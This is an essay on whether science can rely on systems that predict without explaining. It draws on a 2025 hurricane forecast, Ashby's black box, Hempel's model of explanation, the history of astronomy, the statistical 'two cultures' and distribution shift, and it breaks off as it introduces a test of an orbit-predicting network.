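# Understanding versus prediction in science: can we use a system whose workings we do not understand?

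## What it means to use a system without understanding it

Scientists usually want a theory or an instrument to predict correctly what nobody has yet observed and to explain why it happens. A system can predict correctly without providing an explanation. Programs that learn from examples now forecast storms and predict the shapes of proteins, and they are often right, although nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they reach their answers. Philosophers, engineers and users disagree about when it is reasonable to rely on such answers and what science would lose by settling for them.

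On the morning of 25 October 2025, a forecaster named Papin at the US National Hurricane Center in Miami had to predict how strong Tropical Storm Melissa, then with winds of 70 mph, would become on its way to Jamaica. Papin could consult a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, which bases its forecasts on patterns in past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In about 40 of the model's 50 alternative forecasts, Melissa became a Category 5 hurricane, the highest class. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin gave physical reasons to expect rapid strengthening: the storm had become more upright, the wind shear that had held it back was affecting it less, and it was moving slowly over water of 30 to 31 °C. But Papin cited uncertainty about the track as a reason not to forecast Category 5, and predicted a peak of 155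 mph, the top of Category 4. Melissa struck Jamaica three days later with winds of 185 mph, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025).

Papin knew a good deal about the storm and knew that the model had been among the Center's best performers that season. But Papin had no explanation of how the model got from the state of the atmosphere to 40 Category 5 storms out of 50. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, told Michigan Public that data goes in and a forecast comes out, "but you don't really know how it came up with that."

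This gap probably made little difference to the advice for Jamaica. Papin told people there to complete all preparations that day, which would also have been the right advice under a Category 5 forecast. The gap may have mattered more for the intensity figure. A forecaster who knew which features of the storm the 40 runs depended on could have asked whether those features would persist if Melissa took another path. Papin could only weigh the number of runs against a general doubt about the track.

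A prediction is a statement of what an observer will find in a case not yet seen, and it is judged only by whether it is right. The model's 40 runs and Papin's 155 mph were predictions. An explanation is an account of why something happens, usually by its causes or by a law it falls under, such as Papin's remarks about warm water and shear. Understanding is a person's grasp of how something works, which shows in the ability to say what would change if conditions changed. Papin could say that Melissa would weaken over the mountains of Jamaica and weaken further once shear increased. Someone can also predict without being able to explain. The physicist Amar Vutha, in *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?*, compares learned systems to the caricature of an uneducated farmer who always knows from experience and a gut feeling which way the weather will turn.

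To use a system as a black box is to work only with its inputs and outputs. This can still be justified reliance, which means acting on a system's outputs with good reason to expect them to be right often enough for the purpose. Opinions differ on what counts as a good reason. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) surveys positions that range from accepting a history of success, backed by tests and expert knowledge, to also requiring a basis in established theory.

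### How a neural network learns to forecast

The storm model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule. Suppose a unit receives 0.5 and 2, its weights are 0.8 and −0.3, and its rule turns negative sums into zero. The sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the unit puts out 0. If the second weight were −0.1, the sum would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the unit would put out 0.2. The weights stay fixed once training is over. Activations are the numbers that the units put out while the network processes one input, and they differ from one input to the next.

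Training sets the weights, which start out arbitrary and produce worthless forecasts. The program computes a forecast from a past state of the atmosphere and compares it with the weather that followed. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions, the errors become small. Nobody chooses the individual values, and there are too many to review one by one. Buijsman and Durán put the typical number of weights in the millions, and in the trillions for the largest networks.

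Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms as training material for the storm model. According to a referee in the peer-review file of Alet and colleagues' *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the scientific paper on the model, the network has to predict six variables at 13 levels of the atmosphere and six more at the surface, on a quarter-degree grid. That comes to 84 numbers at each of about a million points, or some 87 million numbers for a single moment, not counting the storm's own position and strength.

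Training adjusts the network's weights only to reduce the measured error in its forecasts, and never rewards a correct account of why storms strengthen. The network makes two forecasts of the same quantity, and the penalty is their average distance from the true value minus half the distance between them. If the true wind speed is 100 knots and the forecasts are 80 and 90, the penalty is 15 − 5 = 10. If they are 90 and 120, it is 15 − 15 = 0. This measure, a version of the continuous ranked probability score, favours pairs that fall on either side of the true value, so the network learns to express uncertainty. Scattering the forecasts widely does not reduce the penalty on average, because both will often land far off on the same side.

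A small error on the training data would prove little, because a program that had merely stored the data would make no error at all. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they measure the error on cases kept out of training. Storm data can naturally be divided by year. According to the model card *weathernext-cyclones* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the published 2023 results came from a version trained only on data through 2022, and the 2024 results from one trained on data through 2023. The version that ran live in 2025 was trained on data through 2024. Google DeepMind reports that the model's three-day forecasts for the storms of 2023 and 2024 were on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

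Such a result is good evidence that the network has learned regularities that hold beyond its training examples, at least for storms like those in the test, though they may not hold when conditions change. It does not show what the regularities are, and it covers only what the score measures. One referee of Alet and colleagues' paper objected that a network trained on point-by-point scores could be accurate about each place and still misrepresent how the weather in different places is related. After revisions, the referee said the concerns were mostly addressed. Another referee had independently checked the model's live forecasts, which are harder than the usual tests, and found that it predicted intensity better than existing models.

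### The storm, the model and the single forecast

People who complain that nobody understands a machine-learned forecast conflate understanding the phenomenon (here, the weather), understanding the model, and understanding one particular output of the model. A person can understand any two of these without understanding the third.

Forecasters measure the skill of their models against a deliberately simple benchmark, "climatology and persistence", which extends a storm's present motion and adjusts it by what past storms in the same region and season have done. A clerk could learn this rule in an afternoon, carry out every step by hand and explain every result without knowing why hurricanes turn. The clerk would understand the model and its output but not the storm. Engineers who build learned models are in a similar but milder position. Remi Lam, who worked on GraphCast, an earlier weather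 network, says in AOL's *How AI will revolutionise the accuracy of the weather forecast* that most of the team had no background in forecasting. They knew how they had built and trained the network, which is only part of understanding it.

A different gap in understanding arises when someone understands the weather and a model's principles but can't say why the model produced a particular storm track on a particular day. The Global Forecast System, the US government's physics-based model, uses equations that describe how wind, moisture and heat move, and meteorologists know them well. Yet its forecast tracks for Melissa had been east of nearly all the others since the storm formed, and Papin discounted them without explaining why they differed.

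We can also learn something about a single output without understanding the whole model. Suppose a forecaster reran Melissa's forecast with cooler water under the storm and found that most of the runs that had reached Category 5 no longer did. She would then know that the forecast depended on water temperature, which would fit what she knows about hurricanes. She would still not know how the network handles temperature in general, or what it would predict for the next storm.

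Buijsman and Durán report a distinction between explaining the process that led to a model's prediction and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. The two are easy to confuse, as the bulletins on Melissa show. On 23 October, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin noted that all 50 runs of the learned model showed a major hurricane, although the storm's broad, lopsided structure was unfavourable for much strengthening in the short term. Papin reconciled the two by explaining that shear would soon drop, and that after a day or so the storm could line up and draw on the warm water. This explanation made the output credible but did not establish that the network had calculated it that way. Papin also noted that two physics-based regional models had moved their tracks north and east, and connected the move with an expected re-forming of the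 storm's centre. Papin gave no cause for the jump in the learned model's average track from the northeastern to the southwestern side of the range of forecasts.

### Answers, reasons and decisions

How much a user needs to understand a system depends on what they want from it. Someone who only wants an answer, such as the likely position of a storm in three days, needs little more than a good record in similar cases. The National Hurricane Center had such a record for WeatherNext by the time Hurricane Melissa formed, late in the season. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that the center's forecasters had by then spent months validating the model.

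Accurate forecasts alone do not explain why something happens, and the storm model is an example. Meteorologists had thought that a good intensity forecast mainly required very fine spatial detail, because the processes that drive a hurricane's strength are concentrated around its core. The learned model forecasts intensity well with cells 28 km across, and a smaller version also does well with 111 km cells. Google DeepMind says that how the models do this is an open research question. Either the large-scale weather carries more information about a storm's strength than scientists had assumed, or the network makes up for the missing detail in some other way, perhaps from the historical storm records. The answer could be a discovery about hurricanes.

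Handing a decision over to a system is different again, because nobody then checks an odd output before it takes effect. When the learned model's track jumped on 23 October, Papin blended it with another forecasting aid and moved the official track only slightly. An automatic system that issued warnings from the model alone would have passed the whole jump on to the public.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that learned models beat the National Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every time range in the 2025 Atlantic season, with Google's model first in forecasting tracks. This gives some support to the view that human adjustments only make the forecast worse. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science operations officer, maintains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official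 forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. He gives no figures and may have a longer period in mind, so the season's scores are better evidence for Atlantic tracks in 2025. But a more accurate track does not determine whom to evacuate or how to word a warning. Those choices depend on the harm a false alarm would do and on how people will respond to the warning, and the model is not trained on either. Google DeepMind leaves official warnings to the national authorities.

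### Ashby's black box

The idea of a black box comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) turned it into a general account of what an observer can learn from outside. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Ashby mentions someone who had to decide, without opening a defective secret bomb-sight, whether it was worth sending back for repair.

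The observer can only vary the inputs and record the outputs. The result is a chronological list, which Ashby calls the protocol. He imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the observer does nothing and the box hums steadily; at 11.19 he pushes a switch and the note rises by an octave; at 11.20 he accidentally touches a button and the box gets 20 °C hotter. According to Ashby, everything that anyone can know about the box comes from rearranging this record.

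The book gives a small example of what rearranging observations can achieve. A box has two input settings, α and β, and four possible output readings, f, g, h and j. Seventeen observations yield 16 transitions, which the observer sorts into a table with a cell for each combination of setting and reading. The entries within each cell agree. With the input at α, for example, h always leads to j. The observer can now predict the box without knowing anything about its parts, but the observations fill only seven of the table's eight cells. The reading g occurred only at the start, and no observed transition leads back to it, so what the box would do from g with the input at β remains unknown.

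A forecaster's file of past forecasts and outcomes is a protocol of this kind, and a storm unlike any in the file corresponds to the empty cell. The comparison is imperfect because no two storms begin from the same state. Ashby acknowledged that no experiment repeats exactly and that the observer has to decide which differences to neglect. A forecaster making this decision already draws on some knowledge of storms.

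Even a full table of inputs and outputs would not determine what is inside the box. Ashby points out that indefinitely many different circuits would conduct only when two relays are both switched on. Likewise, we could not tell from a flawless record of storm forecasts whether the forecasting network computes anything that corresponds to wind shear or ocean heat, or gets the same numbers another way.

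Unlike Ashby's box, the storm model is open to inspection. Google DeepMind published its weights in August 2026, so anyone can now read every number inside it. Forecasters still use it as a black box, because they cannot tell from these numbers which steps matter to whether a forecast is right. Philosophers call this condition opacity, and a system can be opaque even when its internals are visible.

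## How prediction and understanding come apart

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether the argument comes before or after the event. If he was right, anyone who can scientifically predict a storm's strength can also explain it, and an unexplained forecast, like the learned model's forecast of Melissa, does not yet count as a scientific prediction. Philosophers soon found cases of prediction without explanation and of explanation without prediction. Statisticians later showed that a false model can predict better than a true one.

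### One form for both

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) began *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Once the mercury warms, it expands much more than the glass, and the column rises. This explanation combines particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, and it is in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. If all these statements are true, the mercury must first drop and then rise.

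Hempel and Oppenheim turned this into a general pattern, in which C1 to Ck state the particular facts, L1 to Lr state the laws, and the sentence E describes the event. An explanation is a valid deduction of E from the Cs and the Ls. The deduction must need at least one law, and the premises must be true and testable by observation or experiment.

A prediction has the same parts as an explanation. We explain when we know that the mercury dropped and then look for the premises, and we predict when we derive the drop from the premises before it happens. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference "pragmatic" because it concerns the situation of the person arguing and leaves the argument itself unchanged. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is not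 enough, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

Hempel later separated two claims within this view. He still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He argued that a good answer to "why did this happen?" must give grounds for expecting the event, at least with reasonable probability. But he conceded that the reverse claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, was open to question. For example, experiments may give excellent grounds for believing that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without giving any hint of why.

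### The barometer and the patient

The falling barometer is the standard example of a prediction that explains nothing. Suppose that a storm follows whenever the barometer falls sharply. The barometer fell sharply this morning, so a storm will follow. The conclusion follows from a general statement and a particular fact, as Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. The argument is a good prediction but fails as an explanation, because the barometer's fall does not cause the storm. The drop in air pressure that lowers the reading is also part of how the storm develops. If someone sealed the barometer in a box and pumped out some of the air, the reading would fall but the weather would not change.

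A defender of Hempel can reply that the general statement is not a real law, because it fails in the sealed box. This reply requires a way to tell laws from reliable correlations, and the obvious way is to ask what causes what. Hempel and Oppenheim could not easily do this, because they had defined the cause of an event as a set of conditions connected to it by a law. The same difficulty arises with a neural network, because training rewards the use of a correlation like the barometer's as readily as the use of a causal relationship.

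The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against the claim, which Hempel still defended, that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction. His example was paresis, a form of paralysis and mental decline that can develop years after a syphilis infection. Only syphilis causes paresis, but few people with syphilis develop it. A doctor who knows that a patient has syphilis should therefore predict that the patient will not get paresis. If the patient does get it, the doctor can still explain it by pointing to the syphilis.

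Hempel answered that the syphilis does not explain the paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. A necessary condition is not usually an explanation. Otherwise, he said, we could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

This reply seems too strict. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and a neighbour who never caught syphilis does not. The comparison with the lottery raises a different question, why this patient has paresis when another patient with syphilis does not, and syphilis doesn't explain that. The partial explanation is still useful, because a doctor who treats syphilis early prevents paresis without being able to say which patients would have developed it. She knows what would change if conditions changed, although her predictions about any one patient are poor.

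The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made a similar point about Darwin. Biologists think the theory of natural selection explains a great deal, yet nobody has used it to predict the appearance of a new species. Hempel responded by separating the story of evolution, which records what appeared and when, from the theory of mutation and selection. He said the story only describes, and that even the theory does not explain why the various kinds of dinosaur arose. This saves his claim, but only by denying that biologists have explained some things they think they have explained.

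### A perfect oracle

If prediction does not bring explanation with it, we can imagine a device that predicts without explaining. An oracle, in this literature, is a black box that correctly predicts the result of any observation. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, argue that even a perfect oracle would not be a scientific theory. They require that scientists be able to grasp how a theory's predictions arise and "to develop a feeling for the consequences" in concrete situations (quoted in Chirimuuta 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*), and an oracle gives them no way to do either.

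De Regt and Dieks call the missing property intelligibility. Their test is whether scientists in a given context can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. A physicist who pictures a gas as fast-moving molecules can say at once that heating it in a closed vessel will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. She needs to calculate only how much it will rise. The builders of a storm network cannot use its weights in this way, so they have to run the network to find out what it will predict.

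*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lays out de Regt's later version of the argument. In this version, science aims at correct explanations, and scientists can construct explanations only from theories they have the skill and judgement to use, so science needs intelligible theories. Someone who wants only predictions from science will reject the first premise.

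Intelligibility on this account depends on the scientists as well as the theory. Erwin Schrödinger complained in the 1920s that matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory, could not be visualised, and he thought that nobody could understand what does not fit our way of thinking in space and time. Werner Heisenberg held that a theory without pictures could still give understanding. If physicists can learn to foresee the consequences of a theory that once seemed impenetrable, users of an oracle might also begin to guess its answers after thousands of questions. But they would then be relying on regularities they had worked out themselves, which would amount to a theory of their own, with the oracle having served as a source of data.

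Instrumentalists hold that a theory is only a tool for prediction, so the oracle would lack nothing that matters. As the physicist David Deutsch describes their position, once we had the oracle, we would need scientific theories only for entertainment. *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding*, from the Psychology of Technology Institute, reports his answer that we would still have to know which experiments to ask about. An oracle could tell us whether a proposed vaccine would work, but someone would have to propose it. This answer is good where the possibilities are open-ended, but weaker where a computer can list the candidates, as it can with small molecules, and ask the oracle about each one.

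Instrumentalists can also appeal to a more modest view of what science is for. According to *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims to "save the phenomena", which a theory does if all its predictions about observable matters are true, even if it is wrong about unobservable ones. This standard is still far higher than a good score on a held-out test, because it covers all observable facts. A storm model that did well in 2023 and 2024 has matched only a small sample of those facts, all from the present climate.

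Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, argues on more practical grounds that an explanation must at least fit the facts, and that in many social and field sciences only purely predictive models do. Researchers in those fields who insist on models drawn from well-understood theory then get neither prediction nor explanation. This is a strong argument against preferring an intelligible theory that fails its tests. It gives no reason to think that a successful predictive model explains anything, but it doesn't depend on that claim.

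### From Ptolemy to Newton

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets accurately long before they could correctly explain why planets move as they do. In the second century, Ptolemy placed a stationary Earth near the centre of his model. Each planet moved on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger circle. The epicycle's centre moved at a varying speed, but its speed would have looked constant from the equant, a point to one side of the larger circle's centre. When a planet was on the inner part of its epicycle, it appeared from Earth to move backwards for a few weeks, as Mars does about every two years.

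Ptolemy's model is false, but it passes de Regt and Dieks's test. A trained astronomer could use it to tell correctly, without calculating, that Mars looks brightest when it appears to move backwards, because it is then nearest to the Earth.

Copernicus put the sun in the middle in 1543 but kept the circles of the old astronomy. Tables calculated from his model could be wrong about Mars by nearly 5 degrees, ten times the width of the full moon, and tables in the Ptolemaic tradition did about as badly. Johannes Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627 reduced the errors for Mars to roughly a sixth of a degree. Popular accounts often say that the new astronomy of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries predicted hardly any better than the old, so astronomers must have adopted it for its simplicity or beauty. This is roughly true of Copernicus's astronomy but not of Kepler's.

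Kepler also recognised that one of his models was false even though it predicted well. Before he arrived at the ellipse, he fitted the orbit of Mars with a circle and an equant, and the model matched the directions Tycho Brahe had measured to within about 2 arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree. But it gave the wrong distances between Mars and the sun. When Kepler corrected the distances within the same scheme, the predicted directions were off by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the moon. He trusted Brahe's measurements and gave up the circle. In the meantime he kept using the false model to calculate directions, because those were accurate.

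Under his eventual laws, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth. The cube of 5.2 is about 141, and the square root of 141 is about 11.9, which is Jupiter's period in years. Kepler's ideas about a force from the sun that drove the planets round were mistaken, but the laws work without them.

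Isaac Newton showed in 1687 why the laws hold. Suppose the sun attracts a planet with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the acceleration the sun produces, GM/r², must equal the acceleration needed to keep the planet on its circle, 4π²r/T². (M is the mass of the sun and G is a constant of nature.) Rearranging gives T² = (4π²/GM) × r³, which is Kepler's rule about periods and distances. The formula also contains the mass of the sun. If the sun were four times as massive, a planet at the same distance would go round in half the time. Nobody could have worked this out from Kepler's rule alone, because all of his planets orbit the same sun.

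Newton's theory at first did little to improve the accuracy of planetary tables. Its predictive advantage appeared when astronomers applied it to new cases. Kepler's laws hold only approximately because the planets also attract one another, and Newton's theory let astronomers calculate the deviations. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return of Halley's comet, which had been away for 76 years. His date for its closest approach to the sun was wrong by about a month. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used unexplained irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within 1 degree of the position he had calculated.

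A model like Ptolemy's can trace almost any repeating path if it has enough circles moving on circles, so a good fit shows little about what keeps a planet on its path. Nobody could have found Neptune by refining such a model. Neural networks are similarly flexible, and one trained on orbits has learned to predict them well without recovering Newton's law of force.

### Whether understanding has to be true

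Newton's theory is also false, strictly speaking. Mercury's orbit turns slowly in space, and Newton's theory leaves 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained, even after accounting for every known planet. Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaced Newton's, gives the right figure. Yet people who calculate tides and satellite orbits with Newton's theory presumably understand something about them.

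Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires truth. Some hold that understanding is factive, meaning that a person understands something only if her beliefs about it are at least mostly true. Others hold that it can rest on idealisations known to be false, such as a planet with all its mass at one point or a gas whose molecules never attract one another. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, takes the second view. He defines understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use a theory to predict how it behaves, and makes intelligibility, rather than truth, the crucial condition. Chirimuuta also prefers a non-factive account, because it makes better sense of a trade-off between accuracy and understanding that she finds in models of the brain.

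Ptolemy's theory is a difficult case for de Regt. Medieval astronomers could use it skillfully to make predictions, so by de Regt's definition they seem to have understood why Mars moves backwards. Most people would say they did not, because Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and skill with epicycles did not make the astronomers' explanation correct. Philosophers who think understanding requires at least approximate truth can naturally distinguish this case from Newton's explanation of the tides, since Newton's theory is approximately true of tides and Ptolemy's is not even approximately true of what the planets orbit.

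Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, divides up the disagreement using de Regt's own distinctions. A person can feel that they have understood, can understand a theory in the sense of being able to use it, and can understand the phenomenon the theory is about. The medieval astronomer understood the theory. Thompson points out that someone may fully understand and use an incorrect theory, and she quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. She also warns against choosing theories because they are easy to grasp, since the true explanation may be complicated and people who insist on simplicity may never find it.

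One partial test of understanding is whether a person could say correctly what would happen if conditions changed. A Newtonian who treats planets as points can say what would happen if the sun were heavier or a new planet arrived, and will go wrong only when the answer depends on details she has left out. An astronomer who knows only Ptolemy's theory has nothing useful to say about either change. By this test, an idealisation does no harm as long as it leaves the relevant answers right. The answers have to be right about the world, so the person needs a theory close enough to the truth to supply them, as well as skill in using it.

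Deep neural networks present a further problem because often nobody has even the skill. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* concludes that such a network would itself give understanding only under conditions that are hard to meet and that researchers typically do not meet. It allows that scientists who use a network may still gain some understanding in other ways. The storm model's success with coarse spatial detail may turn out to be an example.

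### Two cultures of statistics

Statisticians have had this debate too. In 2001 Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest prediction method, described two cultures in statistics. Members of the data modelling culture start by assuming how nature produced the data. They might assume, for instance, that blood pressure rises by a fixed amount with each year of age, plus some random variation, and then estimate that amount. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process that produced the data as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases.

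Logistic regression is a typical tool of the data modelling culture. It estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack, by giving each factor a coefficient. If the coefficient for smoking is 0.7, smokers have about twice the odds of a heart attack as non-smokers when the other factors are the same, because e to the power of 0.7 is about 2. A doctor can compare this with what she knows. A random forest trained on the same patients may predict more accurately, but it contains no single number for the effect of smoking. The regression coefficient, however, can safely be read as that effect only if the assumed model is right and no important factor is missing.

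In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) connects the algorithmic culture with instrumentalism through Vladimir Vapnik, who co-created another widely used learning method. Vapnik made prediction the goal and treated what a model reveals about the world as secondary. Ratti argues that opacity is a problem only for some scientific goals. In cancer genomics, for example, biologists who want to know the mechanism of a cancer have to match the parts of a model to genes, proteins and processes and see how these act on one another, which they cannot do with a large learned model. Biologists can still use such a model to sort tumours into molecular types, because they can check its classes against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how it works.

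This seems right about each goal separately, but Ratti adds that the tools also influence which goals scientists pursue. A laboratory that adopts learned models will find classification easier than discovering mechanisms, and may gradually turn to the questions it can answer with those models. Biologists could then lose interest in mechanisms even if no one has argued that mechanisms do not matter.

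### When the false model predicts better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields wrongly assume that the model closest to the truth will also predict best. Without that assumption, we have less reason to expect the two cultures to converge. Yarkoni (2017) writes that in psychology, a biased and psychologically implausible model can often systematically outperform a more realistic one.

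Suppose, for example, that a treatment changes patients' scores on some scale by 0.3 points on average, and that individual results scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 2. A researcher has results from 25 patients and wants to predict the next one. She knows that the treatment may have an effect, so she uses the correct model, in which the average is unknown, and estimates it by the average of her 25 results. A colleague wrongly assumes that the treatment does nothing and predicts 0.

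Neither of them can predict the random scatter of the next patient, which adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error of both. The researcher's estimate also varies by chance from one group of 25 patients to another. The variance of an average is the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations, so estimating the mean adds 4/25 = 0.16 to her error. Her colleague estimates nothing, so he avoids this error, but his prediction is always 0.3 below the true mean, which adds 0.3² = 0.09. His total is 4.09 and hers is 4.16, so the false model predicts better.

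With more data, the result reverses and the true model predicts better. The researcher's extra error with n patients is 4/n, which is below her colleague's 0.09 once she has at least 45 patients. With 100 patients, her extra error is only 0.04, while his stays at 0.09 however many patients he sees.

The researcher with 25 patients was still right to include the effect if she wanted to know whether the treatment works. Her colleague's better predictions would have misled anyone who took them as evidence that it does not. The difference between 4.09 and 4.16 is so small relative to the random scatter that a modest held-out test could easily reverse the ranking of the two models. Kepler could detect his model's error much more easily, because his circle was off by 8 arcminutes and Brahe's measurements were accurate to about 1 or 2. A false model is most likely to predict better than a true one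 when effects are small, data are noisy and observations are few, as they often are in psychology and medicine.

*Prediction as proxy for explanation* (2022) distinguishes a model's predictive performance from its parameter recoverability, which is its ability to recover the true parameter values that generated the data. Researchers can measure predictive performance on any new data, but they can check parameter recoverability directly only in artificial settings where they already know the true values. They then have to hope that the real data resemble those settings closely enough. Prediction may be attractive as a standard partly because scientists can check it.

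### What 4.9 million publications show

If scientists have been moving from Breiman's data modelling culture to the algorithmic one, the change should be visible in what they publish. To look for it, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, listed 255 machine-learning techniques and related terms, from linear regression to ChatGPT. They searched OpenAlex, a large database of scholarly publications, for works from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of these terms in the title or abstract, and found 4,945,090. They removed some obvious false matches, such as uses of "neural network" in neuroscience, where it may refer to real neurons.

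They then labelled each technique "inference", "prediction" or "other". Linear and logistic regression count as inference, because they measure the contribution of particular variables. Neural networks and methods that combine many models count as prediction. To follow the techniques over time, they gave each publication a weight of one, divided it among the terms the publication mentions, and calculated each technique's share of the total weight for every year.

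Over the whole period, logistic regression was the most common technique. It appeared in 11% of the publications, compared with 7% for linear regression and 4% for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. But the shares of both kinds of regression have fallen since 2016, while deep learning has grown rapidly. The fall was especially large in the health, life and social sciences, where researchers have traditionally expected to be able to interpret a model. The trend is less uniform in individual fields. When Méndez Isla and colleagues compared the years up to 2015 with the years since, regression had become less common in medicine, engineering and agricultural science, but had held steady or gained slightly in economics, business and the social sciences.

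The study identifies a second shift, after 2022, towards large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text). Researchers who train their own network on their own data can at least report how they did it, but those who prompt a company's model control only the prompt. They often cannot describe the training data or find out when the company changes the model, so other scientists may be unable to repeat the work, whether or not anyone understands the network.

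Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that scientific legitimacy increasingly rests on predictive performance instead of interpretable explanation. They have strong evidence that deep learning has spread, but much weaker evidence that scientists' aims have changed, because they classify techniques as inference or prediction, and scientists can use a technique for a purpose that doesn't match its label. Doctors use logistic regression to predict a patient's risk of a heart attack. The hurricane forecasters' benchmark of climatology and persistence consists of regression equations and is used only for prediction. They classify principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few, as inference, although it is often just a first step towards prediction. And a biologist may train a neural network to find out which parts of a gene matter.

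Regression could also appear in more papers every year and still lose share, because papers on deep learning are multiplying faster. To account for this, the researchers compared each technique's growth with the growth of its whole scientific domain, and they report that regression now grows more slowly than the average in the health and social sciences. But their measure uses the technique's share of machine-learning publications, not the number of papers that mention it. If a domain and its papers on logistic regression both grow by 5% a year, while machine-learning publications as a whole grow by 20%, the share of logistic regression falls by about an eighth (1.05/1.20 = 0.875). The measure then shows logistic regression growing more slowly than the domain, although both grew at the same rate.

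Abstracts are also an imperfect guide. Authors may not bother to mention a routine regression, or may mention one only as the older method that a neural network has outperformed. To find out whether aims have changed, someone would have to read a sample of the papers from each period and record whether the authors wanted to forecast an outcome, estimate an effect or describe a mechanism, and what evidence they gave of success.

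## Whether accurate predictions carry over to new conditions

The main practical argument for understanding is that a system in long use will eventually meet cases unlike those in its tests. A predictor that has not captured the underlying law will then fail, but a person who understands the law can foresee the failure or correct it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of a network that merely predicts where planets will appear in the sky, which "could never send a rocket to the moon".

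Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which they trained or tested it. In a well-known example, Google Flu Trends began in 2008 to estimate from web searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. Google's engineers had chosen, from 50 million search phrases, the 45 that best matched past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The estimates came out a week or two before the CDC's own. But in spring 2009 they missed the first wave of swine flu, which arrived outside the usual season. Google revised the model. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

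Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had led people to search for flu terms more often. Anyone who asked why people type these phrases could have foreseen this kind of problem, because people may search for flu when they fear it or when Google suggests the search, even if they aren't ill. But Lazer and colleagues found that the predictions could be improved without a theory of epidemics. Projecting the CDC's old figures forward did better than Google's model, and combining the two did better still. The error lasted two years because nobody acted on a comparison that anyone could have made every week.

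How soon conditions change depends on the subject. The planets will keep to nearly the same orbits for a very long time, but the weather is already changing. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, and that climate scientists expect them to be broken by wider margins. Weather forecasters can therefore be sure that their models will be used in new conditions. It is less clear that a model without the underlying law must fail in those conditions.

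### Planets without gravity

To test that claim, researchers need a case where they already know the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravity.

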